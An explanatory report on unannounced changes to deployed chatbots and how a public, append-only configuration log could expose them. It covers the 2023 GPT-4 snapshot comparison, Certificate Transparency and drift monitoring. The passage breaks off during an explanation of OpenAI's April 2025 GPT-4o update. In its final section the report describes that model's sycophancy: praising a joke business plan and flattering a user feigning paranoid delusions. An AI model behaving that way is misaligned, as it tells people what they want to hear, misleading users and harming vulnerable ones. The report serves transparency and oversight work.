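# Silent Changes to Deployed Chatbots and What a Configuration Log Would Have Shown

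## What a configuration log would record

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok is an online service, and the company that runs it can replace almost any part of it without changing its name. The company announces some changes, but people learn of others only because the answers start to look different or because the company later explains a fault. The better documented cases include researchers' 2023 measurements of OpenAI's GPT-4, the April 2025 update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew within days, and the 2025 edits to the instructions behind Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

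A chatbot's configuration is everything that determines how it answers: the model's weights, the system prompt, the routing, filters, tools, sampling settings and serving code. A configuration log would be a public, timestamped, append-only record of changes to that configuration. Its keeper could add entries but could not alter or remove old ones unnoticed. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, no such log covered these chatbots, so any account of what one would have shown is a reconstruction.

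### The path of one message

When a user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets, the app sends the question and the earlier conversation to the company's servers, where routing rules select the model that will answer. These rules may send easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a large model, or send one user in twenty to a version being tested. They also determine which model developers get when they request one by name through an API, the interface for other programs. The name may identify a snapshot, which is one fixed version and usually has a date in its name, or it may be an alias, which the provider can redirect from one snapshot to another. A routing change can give the user a different model overnight or halfway through a conversation.

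Next the server assembles the text that the model will process. It puts the system prompt, a set of instructions from the provider, before the user's question, and it may add passages from retrieved documents or descriptions of tools such as web search. Because the system prompt is ordinary text, an employee can edit it in minutes without retraining the model, and the new wording can apply to the next question about ibuprofen.

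The assembled text then goes through the model, whose weights are the billions of numbers that training produced. The company changes the weights when it trains the model further and swaps in the new file. It can also quantize them, storing each number with fewer bits so that the model runs faster and costs less, with some loss of precision. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports, for example, that Together AI, which hosts other companies' models, serves the open model gpt-oss-120b in a compact number format called MXFP4, while Groq, another hosting firm (unrelated to Grok), serves the same weights at a precision it does not disclose.

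A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. For each position the weights yield a score z for every candidate token, and the sampling settings turn scores into a choice. The best known setting is the temperature T, which enters the probability of token i like this:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

If a model is choosing between only two tokens, with scores 2 and 1, the first has a probability of about 73% at a temperature of 1 and about 88% at a temperature of 0.5. Changing this one number in a settings file therefore makes the answers vary less, even though the model itself is unchanged.

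Filters, often small models themselves, check the question, the answer or both, and can block or replace what the main model wrote. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Microsoft's Azure cloud turns on a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API lacks, so the same OpenAI model behaves differently depending on where a customer buys it. The serving code splits the calculation across many chips, batches requests from different users and sends back the finished text. A bug in this code can make answers worse even if nothing else changes.

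### When a change counts as silent

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects what users see without corresponding public disclosure. Their working definition requires the disclosure to tie the change to a specific named version and an effective date. This report uses "silent change" in the same sense, regardless of the company's intent. A company that announces "improvements" without giving a version or date has still made a silent change. So has a company that adjusts a safety filter without announcing it, even if the model's weights stay the same.

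The two researchers sort changes into layers. The model layer covers new weights from further training, distillation (training one model on another's output) and quantization. The system layer covers system prompts, filters, document search, tools, routing, the amount of computation per answer, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. The surface layer covers differences between a company's chatbot and its API, and the substitution of one model for another mid-session. Their list omits sampling settings and serving code, which fit best in the system layer. The division matters because, they say, current rules for AI companies apply mainly to the model layer, while many of the changes happen in the system layer.

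The weak word in the definition is "materially", because somebody has to judge whether an edit matters, and the company usually judges first and alone. Abraham and Bucknall observe that regulations use similar words ("material", "substantial") and rarely say where the threshold lies. They propose, in part, a "component trigger", which requires a company to log any change to a system prompt, a filter, a routing policy or another listed part within a fixed period, whatever the measured effect. A configuration log would likewise record every such change, from a corrected typing error to a disastrous rewrite. The company would no longer decide which changes are important enough to record, but readers would face a long list of mostly harmless entries.

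### DigiNotar and the public logs for certificates

Web security had a comparable problem some years earlier. When a browser opens a secure page, it checks a certificate, a signed file that ties a web address to a cryptographic key. The browser relies on several hundred certificate authorities to sign these files truthfully. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into one of them, the Dutch company DigiNotar. *Black Tulip* (2012), the security firm Fox-IT's final report to the Dutch interior ministry, dates the first rogue certificate to 10 July. DigiNotar's staff discovered rogue certificates on 19 July, revoked those they knew of, and believed by the end of the month that they had contained the incident. They had missed one for google.com, which an attacker used to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, nearly all of them in Iran. The public had no sign of this until a Gmail user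 posted a browser warning on a Google support forum on 28 August, 49 days after the first rogue certificate and 40 days after DigiNotar's own discovery.

Fox-IT identified 531 rogue certificates but could not confirm that the list was complete. DigiNotar had generally stored its log files on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and the investigators found evidence of tampering. They could therefore treat suspicious entries as clues, but could not conclude from a lack of them that the intruder had done nothing.

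Two years later, *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) set out a protocol for public, append-only logs of every certificate that the authorities issue. Laurie's article of the same title in the magazine ACM Queue starts with DigiNotar and goes on to incidents at Comodo, TürkTrust and ANSSI. The logs let the owner of a web address see that somebody has issued a certificate in its name, though they do not prevent an authority from issuing a bad one. Laurie expected a delay of at least some hours and possibly a couple of days before the owner could see the certificate. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), which describes the protocol's successor, notes that the mechanism could log any form of binary data, given some rule about what may go in. A record of chatbot configurations would be one such use.

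### How an append-only log works

The basic tool is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a digest. The 2013 protocol uses SHA-256, whose digests are 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same digest, but changing a single comma gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given digest. A company can therefore publish a system prompt's digest while keeping the prompt private. If it later releases the prompt, anyone can hash the text and check whether the result matches the logged digest.

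An entry contains a digest, a time and perhaps a description. Imagine a log for an invented chatbot called Larch, with four entries:

- E1, 3 March: new weights
- E2, 10 March: system prompt, version 41
- E3, 14 March: system prompt, version 42
- E4, 20 March: system prompt, version 41 again

The log software hashes each entry to make a leaf, hashes the leaves in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the final value is its root. In the calculation for Larch below, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two byte strings.

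```
L1 = H(0x00 ‖ E1)        L2 = H(0x00 ‖ E2)
L3 = H(0x00 ‖ E3)        L4 = H(0x00 ‖ E4)

A  = H(0x01 ‖ L1 ‖ L2)   B  = H(0x01 ‖ L3 ‖ L4)

R4 = H(0x01 ‖ A ‖ B)     (the root for four entries)
```

The extra byte in front, 0x00 for an entry and 0x01 for a pair, keeps anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. The log's operator then signs the root together with the time and the number of entries. The signature prevents the operator from later denying having published that root, which depends on every entry beneath it.

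Suppose a journalist has a copy of E3 and wants proof that it is in the log. The operator sends her two values, L4 and A, and does not need to show her any other entry. She computes L3 from E3, B from L3 and L4, and the root from A and B, then compares that root with the signed R4. If they match, E3 is in the tree, because producing other values that lead to the same root would require breaking the hash function.

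Proof that nobody has altered the earlier entries works in much the same way. A second reader saved the signed root on 14 March, when the log had three entries. With an odd number of leaves the last one joins the tree a level higher, so the root he saved is

R3 = H(0x01 ‖ A ‖ L3).

On 20 March he fetches R4 and asks the operator whether the first three entries have changed. The operator sends L3, L4 and A. He recomputes R3 from A and L3 and checks it against his saved copy, then computes R4 from A, L3 and L4 and checks it against the R4 he fetched. If both match, the new log is the old log plus one entry. If the operator had changed the date in E2 in the meantime, L2 and therefore A would have been different, and no set of values would pass both checks.

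This design suits certificate logs because it keeps proofs small. In a log with a million entries, a proof of inclusion needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A configuration log would be much smaller. A company that made twenty changes a day would add 7,300 entries a year, few enough for anyone to download the whole log. For chatbots, the most important parts of the design would be the signed root and the practice of saving it somewhere the company does not control.

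An operator can pass the mathematical checks and still cheat by keeping two internally consistent logs, showing one to the public and the other to an auditor. In 2013 Laurie and his co-authors were confident that readers would catch this promptly by comparing their signed roots, since two conflicting roots signed by the same operator prove misconduct. In 2021 Laurie and colleagues were more guarded. They conceded that a log can defeat the checks by showing different clients different views, left the remedy outside the document, and concluded that for now users must treat each log as a trusted third party. This matters more for a chatbot company that runs its own log than for one that submits entries to someone else's.

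A log also needs readers. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, the network company that uses that internet address for a well-known public service. Zhang (2025) publicly reported several of them in *Incident Report* on 3 September 2025. The next day, Cloudflare wrote in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that it had learned of them only in the past few days. Certificate Transparency, the public logging system for certificates, was twelve years old by then, and Cloudflare is about as expert a potential reader as it could have.

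### One edit in three forms

How much a reader could learn from a configuration log depends on what each entry contains. Take E3, the edit to Larch's system prompt on 14 March, and suppose it altered the instruction that governs questions about medicines. Three versions of the entry might look like this (the digests, like everything else about Larch, are invented):

```
DIGEST-ONLY
time       14 March, 09:00 UTC
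digest     5e0c…b7d1

LABELLED
time       14 March, 09:00 UTC
digest     5e0c…b7d1
component  system prompt, version 42 (replaces 41)
product    Larch, web and mobile apps
traffic    10% of conversations

FULL-TEXT
all of the above, plus
removed    "If asked about two medicines, name any
            known interactions."
added      "If asked about medicines, answer in one
            sentence and suggest a pharmacist."
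```

An entry containing just a digest shows only that some component changed, and when. A user who noticed on 15 March that the ibuprofen answer had become curt could find that the configuration had changed the day before, which would make the impression harder to dismiss as imagined. Digests also show when a company restores an earlier version. The digest for version 41 of the prompt appears on 10 March and again on 20 March, so a reader can tell that it was put back without seeing its content. If someone gets the chatbot to reveal its instructions, the digest can confirm the leaked text, but only if the text is exact down to every space and comma.

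A labelled entry narrows the search to the system prompt and gives the share of traffic that received the edit. If the edit is live in a tenth of conversations, one user who complains of curt answers and another who sees no difference can both be right. A researcher who tests the service with a few dozen questions may miss the change.

Only the full-text entry connects the edit to the answer about ibuprofen. But a company may regard the wording of its prompts as a trade secret, and people could use the text of a filter rule to get around the filter. A full-text entry for a change to the weights would mean publishing the model itself, so a company that keeps its weights private could realistically offer only a labelled entry. A label such as "new weights, version 7" does not describe what the new weights do.

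Even the full text would not show why the company made the edit or who approved it. Companies can keep that information in internal records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a record that links each deployed version, prompt template, sampling setting and rollout control to the people who authorized it. It illustrates the need with an imagined bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank's reviewers have to find out which version was live and who approved it, but the information is spread across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. An audit trail of this kind holds far more than a configuration log would, but only reviewers with permission can read it, whereas anyone could read the log.

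### What the operator submits and what the servers run

Nobody can delete a published entry from an append-only log unnoticed, but this does not ensure that the entry was true or that the operator recorded every change. A missing entry therefore does not prove that nothing happened. The same was true of DigiNotar's log files, where entries could also be deleted. The choice of components to log matters too. In July 2025, xAI was already publishing Grok's prompts, but the cause of Grok's trouble was in code it did not publish.

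To prevent omissions from its logs, Certificate Transparency calls for browsers to reject any certificate that arrives without a log's signed promise to include it. An intruder like the one at DigiNotar would have to either log the google.com certificate, where Google could see it, or leave it out and have browsers reject it. Chatbot apps make no such check, and the message about ibuprofen arrives with nothing a user could compare with a log. API responses usually name a model, but Abraham and Bucknall stress that this name is the provider's own assertion, and they found no public way to verify it at any of the nine providers they surveyed.

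Partial remedies exist. The hosting firm Replicate identifies each deployed version by a digest of its content and keeps old versions available, which Abraham and Bucknall regard as proof that a live service can offer fixed, checkable versions. A more ambitious remedy uses trusted hardware, chips that can sign a statement about the software they are running. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) combine such hardware with transparency logs so that an outsider can follow a model from training to deployment. Among the risks they list is a provider that serves a smaller model than the customer expects. They tested their prototype on the fine-tuning of two existing models, a version of the language model BERT and a tool for ranking search results. Covering a chatbot service that changes several times a week would be a much larger undertaking. Without such tools, a configuration log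 is a dated public statement that the company cannot take back and that others can hold against it if the statement turns out to be false.

### The test and the times to compare

How much a log would have helped in a real episode depends on when its entries appear. Throughout this report, we assume that an entry becomes public as soon as the new configuration starts to serve traffic, including trial traffic. This assumption favors the log, since a real one could be slower. Certificate logs allow a delay, Abraham and Bucknall's component trigger comes with a reporting period, and a company might well ask for a few days. In an episode that lasts sixteen hours, an entry delayed by one day would appear too late to serve as a warning.

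The test for each episode has three parts: which entry would have appeared and when, who could have acted on it, and what it would not have shown. The second part is easy to skip, but it often determines whether the log would have helped. A developer who sees that an alias has moved can go back to the old snapshot if the provider still offers it. A researcher can rerun a set of test questions the same afternoon. Most users can do little except stop using the product, and then only if somebody tells them about the entry.

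The comparison uses five times. The change is when users first receive answers from the new configuration. The first public sign is the earliest published evidence from anyone, such as a social media complaint or a set of measurements, that the answers have changed. The acknowledgement is the provider's first public confirmation that it changed something or that something is wrong. The reversal is the return to an earlier configuration, or another change that removes the effect. The explanation is the first public account of the cause. The order can vary. DigiNotar began to revoke certificates in July without telling the public, and *Operation Black Tulip*, a comment by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, faults the company for not immediately reporting the attack to customers or government. DigiNotar revoked the google.com certificate on 29 August, a day after the first public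 sign. The first detailed account followed on 5 September, when the Dutch state published Fox-IT's interim findings.

Between the change and the first public sign of it, a log could have been the earliest evidence available to anyone outside the company. After that, an entry could still have settled whether anything had changed, or helped users identify the right component when they were guessing at the wrong one. However, a reader in the first interval, without hindsight, would have seen the relevant entry among dozens of others, most of them inconsequential. In a digest-only log, all the entries would have looked alike.

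## The 2023 comparison of two GPT-4 snapshots

GPT-4 became available to ChatGPT's paying subscribers on 14 March 2023, and by early summer many users were convinced that it had become worse. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) appeared on 18 July and seemed to prove them right. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, researchers from Stanford and Berkeley, had asked a March and a June version of the model the same questions. Accuracy on questions about prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%.

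This comparison is probably the best known measurement of behavior drift, a measured change over time in how a named service answers the same questions. Abraham and Bucknall cite it among studies of systems that change substantially, often without notice to users. But as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out, the two versions compared were explicitly different. OpenAI had announced the June version, put a date in its name and kept the March version available. The sharp drop in scores on prime numbers came largely from the choice of test questions.

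### Two named versions and eight tasks

Developers could request either version through OpenAI's API, as gpt-4-0314 or gpt-4-0613, where the digits give the month and day. The researchers kept the default system prompt and set the temperature to 0.1, which leaves little to chance: a token whose score is one point ahead of its only rival has a probability above 99.99%. They did the same with two snapshots of GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper model. The July paper covered four tasks. A later revision covered eight, with these results for GPT-4:

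| Task | What the researchers counted | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite? | correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting happy numbers | correct answers | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions | direct answers | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion survey | questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Code, exactly as returned | programs that passed | 52% | 10% |
| Code, non-code text removed | programs that passed | 52% | 70% |
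| Multi-hop questions | exact matches | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam | correct answers | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Visual puzzles | exact matches | about 25% | 27.4% |

Several of the largest differences have more to do with format than with ability. For the code test, the researchers took the 50 newest easy problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. They asked for only the code and sent each reply unedited to the site's automatic judge. The March version returned only the code. The June version added the formatting marks that chat windows use to display code, and the judge rejected the whole reply. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the June version solved 35 of the 50 problems and the March version 26. With so few problems, the gain could be luck, but it is certainly not a decline. The new format would have been no trouble for someone copying programs out of a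 chat window, but a company whose software ran the replies automatically would have seen most of them fail.

In the multi-hop test, format had the opposite effect. These questions require several facts from different places, and GPT-4 answered them through LangChain, a software framework that let it search Wikipedia and required each reply to be in a fixed format. In one example, the March version correctly worked out that two people were both Democrats but did not use that format, so the software returned an error instead of the answer. The March score of 1.2% is therefore at least partly due to formatting errors, and the June score, about thirty times higher, does not show that the June version knew thirty times as much.

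The researchers' diagnosis was that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, which they tested separately. In one test, they asked for a yes or no in square brackets. The March version complied 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%. The June version still used the brackets but capitalized the word inside them. On three simple formatting instructions, the two versions were within four points of each other. The June version had more trouble with combined instructions. When asked to remove quotation marks and add a comma to each word, it scored 24 points lower than the March version.

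The test on happy numbers shows most clearly what had changed. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. Seven is happy because it leads to 49, 97, 130, 10 and then 1. The researchers asked GPT-4 how many happy numbers lay in a given range, with and without an instruction to work step by step (chain-of-thought prompting).

| | March | June |
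|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| With the instruction | 83.6% | 35.2% |

The June version was slightly better than the March version at answering directly, but the benefit of the instruction fell from 56.6 points to 3.2. Most of the time, the June version replied that the range contained exactly one happy number.

The opinion survey consisted of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls. GPT-4 picked an option nearly every time in March, but in June it mostly declined, with replies such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". Its replies to sensitive questions shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, partly because it no longer explained its refusals. Whether these changes were improvements depends on what the user wanted.

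### How much the same version disagreed with itself

A difference between two runs means little unless we know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. The researchers checked this with GPT-3.5 on the opinion survey. GPT-3.5 was suitable because it answered almost every question in both months, whereas GPT-4 had stopped answering most of them.

Between the March and June snapshots, 27% of GPT-3.5's opinions changed. Two runs of the March snapshot disagreed on 2.8% of the questions, and two runs of the June snapshot disagreed on 7.0%. Even the larger figure is only about a quarter of 27%, so variation between runs doesn't explain most of the change between the snapshots.

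Some disagreement can remain even at such a low temperature, because the scores from which the model chooses its tokens also vary slightly. Chauvin and colleagues explain that a server processes each request in a batch with other people's, and that the next identical request may go to different chips. Both can slightly alter the calculation, which is enough to change the result when two answers are almost tied.

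The check covers one model and one task, so it gives no margin of error for GPT-4 on the other tasks. Noise could not plausibly explain the 75-point gap on the opinion survey or the 42-point gap on unedited code, but it might explain the four-point loss on the medical exam and the two-point gain on visual puzzles.

### The dispute over prime numbers

The July paper spread quickly, and many readers took it as confirmation that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse, perhaps to save money. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, examined the researchers' data and found a problem with the headline result. The test asked 500 questions of the form "Is 17077 prime?", and all the numbers were prime.

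The two critics tested the same four models on 500 composite numbers. They found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed that a number was prime, while the June version almost always guessed that it was composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. The critics called all four models "equally awful". Even in its longer replies, GPT-4 mostly listed the steps of a check without carrying them out. In one reply, the March version listed the primes by which it would have to divide 19997, then said that none of them divided it, without doing a single division.

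Guessing the same answer every time can produce almost any score, depending on the questions. A model that always answers "composite" scores 0% on a set of primes and, with no change in ability, 50% on a set with equal numbers of primes and composites. A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on the first set and 50% on the second.

The researchers accepted the point and added composites. In *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*, a shorter workshop version of the study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou report 84% accuracy for March and 51% for June on the mixed set. The June score is close to what a model would get by always answering "composite". The March score looks harder to dismiss, because it is far above the 50% that any constant answer would earn. It also seems to contradict the critics, who had found the March version useless on composites.

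The revised paper drew its test numbers from all composites in the range, while the critics used only products of two primes and excluded any with a factor below 30, so that a model could not take shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Of the roughly 16,900 composites between 1,000 and 20,000, the range the critics used, only about 900, or 5%, have no factor below 30. About two thirds of the 16,900 end in an even digit or a 5, which is enough to show that they are composite.

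Suppose, then, that a model looks at the last digit, answers "composite" if it is even or a 5, and otherwise always guesses "prime":

| Strategy or model | Primes only | Half primes, half composites |
|---|---|---|
| Always "prime" | 100% | 50% |
| Always "composite" | 0% | 50% |
| Last digit, otherwise "prime" | 100% | about 84% |
| Last digit, otherwise "composite" | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 84.0% |
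| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 51.1% |

The crude rule in the third row scores almost exactly what the March version did. This shows that a score of 84% requires very little arithmetic, and that a model could fall from 84% to 50% just by changing its default guess for the difficult numbers. The match may be a coincidence, and it does not establish how GPT-4 arrived at its answers. The revised result is compatible with the critics' finding, because a model that followed this rule would call all of their composites prime, since the last digit does not help to identify them.

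More generally, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capabilities from its behavior. A capability is something the model can do given a suitable prompt, while behavior is what it does in response to a particular prompt. In their account, capabilities come from pre-training, which takes months and is so expensive that companies never repeat it for the same model. Companies regularly fine-tune the model afterward, which is cheaper and can bring out or suppress a capability. One would therefore expect a chatbot's behavior to change considerably while its capabilities stay much the same.

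The happy numbers fit this description. The June version did not work through the steps when asked, but the test used fixed prompts, so another wording might have brought the steps back. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced the loss of step-by-step reasoning on the prime questions. They did not dispute that GPT-4 had changed, only that the paper contained evidence of lost capability. They also report that Zaharia confirmed he and his co-authors were not alleging deliberate degradation, which OpenAI had denied.

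The distinction matters less to someone whose software has just stopped working. The critics concede that a person with a carefully tested prompt gains little from hearing that the capability still exists but needs a new prompt. The distinction hardly matters for a configuration log, since the new weights would have had a new digest whether they were better or worse.

### The switch that OpenAI announced and the one it did not

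OpenAI announced gpt-4-0613 in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), dated 13 June, and gave notice that the alias "gpt-4" would switch to the new model on 27 June. Developers could keep using the old model by requesting gpt-4-0314. The change was not silent, since OpenAI published the version name and effective date two weeks in advance.

If a log with labelled entries had existed, it might have looked like this (a reconstruction, with question marks where the public record gives no answer):

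```
13 June   API      snapshot gpt-4-0613 available
27 June   API      alias gpt-4 now serves gpt-4-0613
                   (before: gpt-4-0314)
?         ChatGPT  GPT-4 option now serves ?
                   (before: ?)
```

The first line would have contained nothing new. The second would have added a little, because it would have recorded when the switch actually happened, while the announcement gave only the plan. Plans slip, and companies often move traffic in stages. OpenAI had evidently made the switch by 20 July, when it added a note to the announcement describing "gpt-4" as pointing to the latest version. A developer whose program broke in the last days of June could have compared the time of the first error with the time of the entry.

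The announcement also shows why an ordinary web page is a weak record. According to the note of 20 July, OpenAI had previously told developers that it would retire the March models on 13 September 2023, but was now extending them to at least 13 June 2024. Yet the text below the note, still dated 13 June 2023, already gives the 2024 date. Somebody appears to have edited it after the plan changed. The edit is harmless and even helpful, but readers can no longer tell from the page what developers read in June. An append-only log would have kept the first date and added the new one after it.

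In the same note, OpenAI promised to make no changes to a pinned model that would affect its outputs. A log could have made this promise somewhat easier to check, because the digest for gpt-4-0314 would have had to stay the same. Customers would still have had to take OpenAI's word that the servers were running the logged file.

The third line matters most because most people who complained about GPT-4 were using ChatGPT, where they could not choose a snapshot. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record GPT-4's arrival on 14 March 2023, and no entry from then until November mentions a change to the GPT-4 model itself. The notes do record that OpenAI added plugins and web browsing, disabled browsing on 3 July, began offering a tool for running code on 6 July, and doubled the message limit on 19 July. They don't show when ChatGPT changed from the March weights to the June weights, whether it did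 so for everyone at once, or whether users received other versions in between.

The company had been more forthcoming a few months earlier. In December 2022 it told users to look for "ChatGPT Dec 15 Version" at the bottom of the screen, and in its entry for 30 January 2023 it reported an upgraded model with better factual accuracy and mathematics.

The 2023 comparison tested two GPT-4 snapshots through the API, so its results apply to ChatGPT only so far as ChatGPT was serving those snapshots in a similar configuration. ChatGPT has its own system prompt, tools and routing, and its behavior can differ greatly from the API's. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a 2026 audit of how chatbots handle delusional or harmful conversations, tested later OpenAI models both through the API and in the chat interface. It reports dramatically different behavior between the two, although OpenAI presents them as the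 same or nearly the same model.

A log could have helped most with the complaints that came before the paper. Many of these dated from the two months or so before mid-July, so some must have preceded the alias switch. Skeptics thought heavy users were just noticing limitations that had always been there. That explanation would have looked stronger if the log had contained no ChatGPT entry for May, though how much stronger would depend on how reliably the company kept the log. An entry for quantized weights or a new system prompt would have given users something specific to ask about. Without a log, both sides argued from impressions until the paper came out, and many people treated its comparison of two API snapshots as the answer.

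Few ChatGPT subscribers could have done much with such a log entry, since they could not go back to an older version. Developers could, but they already had OpenAI's announcement of the new model. Researchers could have acted soonest, because gpt-4-0613 was available for 35 days before the July paper came out and a test with 50 programming problems takes an afternoon. But they would have had to think of testing for extra formatting marks. A label such as "new weights" would not have suggested that test, and OpenAI had described the new model as improved.

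### Watching one name over time

To catch an unannounced change, researchers have to keep testing the same model name, which used to be expensive. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Their own method costs about 14 cents a year for each endpoint (one model at one provider's address).

It works by sending the single letter "x" and requesting a single token in reply. Some APIs return not only the token but also the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each of the leading candidates. These numbers fluctuate around an average even when nothing has changed. Every hour the monitor therefore compares the averages from two adjacent windows of 24 readings:

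S = (1/n) Σ |a₁(i) − a₂(i)|

Here a₁(i) and a₂(i) are the average log probabilities of token i in the two windows, and n is the number of tokens. The monitor reports a change if S exceeds 1.0 and is at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. In laboratory tests on small open models, this kind of comparison could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

For more than four months in 2025, the team watched 189 endpoints at ten providers and found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints at seven providers. It found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with openly published weights, where customers might assume they know what they are getting. One was on xAI's grok-4.

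These changes are only suspected, because nobody outside the companies knows what happened. The team asked some of the providers. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new chips or new serving software, and in one case only the conversion of tokens into text seems to have changed. A labelled log entry would have identified what changed. The result for OpenAI is also limited, because the monitor covered only models that return log probabilities, used a deliberately strict threshold, and did not cover ChatGPT.

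The snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 was one of the OpenAI models in which no change was detected, but two studies from 2026 show how hard it is to interpret other evidence about the same model name. The first, *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), used it as the evaluator in an experiment on AI agents that adapt to feedback. The effect under study averaged 1.176 on the researchers' scale over eight runs in May 2026, and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper reports that the researchers verified the protocol and the endpoint, and concludes that a silent model update is the only plausible explanation. This conclusion is too strong. Such a complete difference is unlikely to be chance, but a fault in the software around a model can also produce a string of zeros, much as LangChain's parser reduced GPT-4's result to 1.2% on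 a task it could do.

The second study, *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026), repeatedly tested the snapshot on the same physics task at a temperature of 1. The average score was about 63%, but scores varied with the hour and the day of the week. Two researchers who each tested the model once, one on a Monday morning and the other on a Friday night, might report a drift that would have disappeared by the following week.

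The same caution applies to *GardenBench*, a set of short daily tests. In its results for 17 to 31 August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5 on the 17th and worse on the 23rd and 26th. Models may improve or degrade after release, as *GardenBench* (2026) infers from such fluctuations, but scores that cross back and forth within ten days look more like noise than a series of updates. The evidence in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) is weaker still. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, and the version it wrote the next day failed one. The study suggests silent infrastructure changes as the cause, but a model that samples its words can write two different functions without any such change.

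*LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports a larger change. Between mid-August and early October, the behavior of GPT-4o and GPT-5 through the API changed dramatically, although the model names and the interface stayed the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes what appears to be the same GPT-5 comparison, in which the balance of harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations reversed within two months. It also notes that OpenAI can redirect the model name used there to an updated version. The same was true of "gpt-4", but here there is no published comparison of the two versions behind the name. A log entry for the alias could have shown whether the name was redirected, which researchers can avoid by pinning the version, or whether a supposedly fixed snapshot changed, which pinning does not prevent.

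*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also criticizes the drift studies it reviews, including the 2023 one, because none specifies the smallest change its measurements could have detected. The closest thing it found was the repeated GPT-3.5 runs, with their figures of 2.8% and 7.0%.

Later designs are more careful. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) repeats a fairness audit that tests how models treat company founders of different sexes, origins and universities. The researchers sent byte-identical prompts to the dated snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 in both rounds and used a separate five-week comparison to measure how much its answers ordinarily vary. They cannot identify the cause of a difference from outside, so they treat it only as a change in what that model name returned. Of the four models they audited in the first round, this was the only one the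 provider still served under the same name by the second.

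## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: new weights and a failed review

In late April 2025, OpenAI replaced the weights of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, with a version that flattered people. The new version praised a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick as genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). It also praised the clarity of a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions. Users identified the problem within a weekend, and OpenAI agreed with them. In 2023, by contrast, users had complained for about two months of a decline that nobody could tie to a dated change.

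Researchers call this sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear even when it is false or bad for them. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. On 2 May it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explained how it had trained, reviewed and released the new version. Most of what outsiders know about the update comes from that post, which the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) compared to a good postmortem of a service outage.

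### How OpenAI made the update

OpenAI says it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. It makes each update by further training a pre-trained model in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to a prompt and receives a score for each. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

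Several reward signals feed into the score. They cover whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Each signal has its own importance, which is also called a weight but has nothing to do with the weights inside the model. OpenAI does not publish its formula. In the simplest version, the total reward R for an answer a is a weighted sum of the signals:

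R(a) = w₁r₁(a) + w₂r₂(a) + …

For the April update, OpenAI combined several candidate changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

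In an invented example, a user asks whether she should put her savings into a shop that sells only odd socks. The model writes two answers, a candid one that doubts the plan and a flattering one that praises it. The primary signal gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.3 and 0.9.

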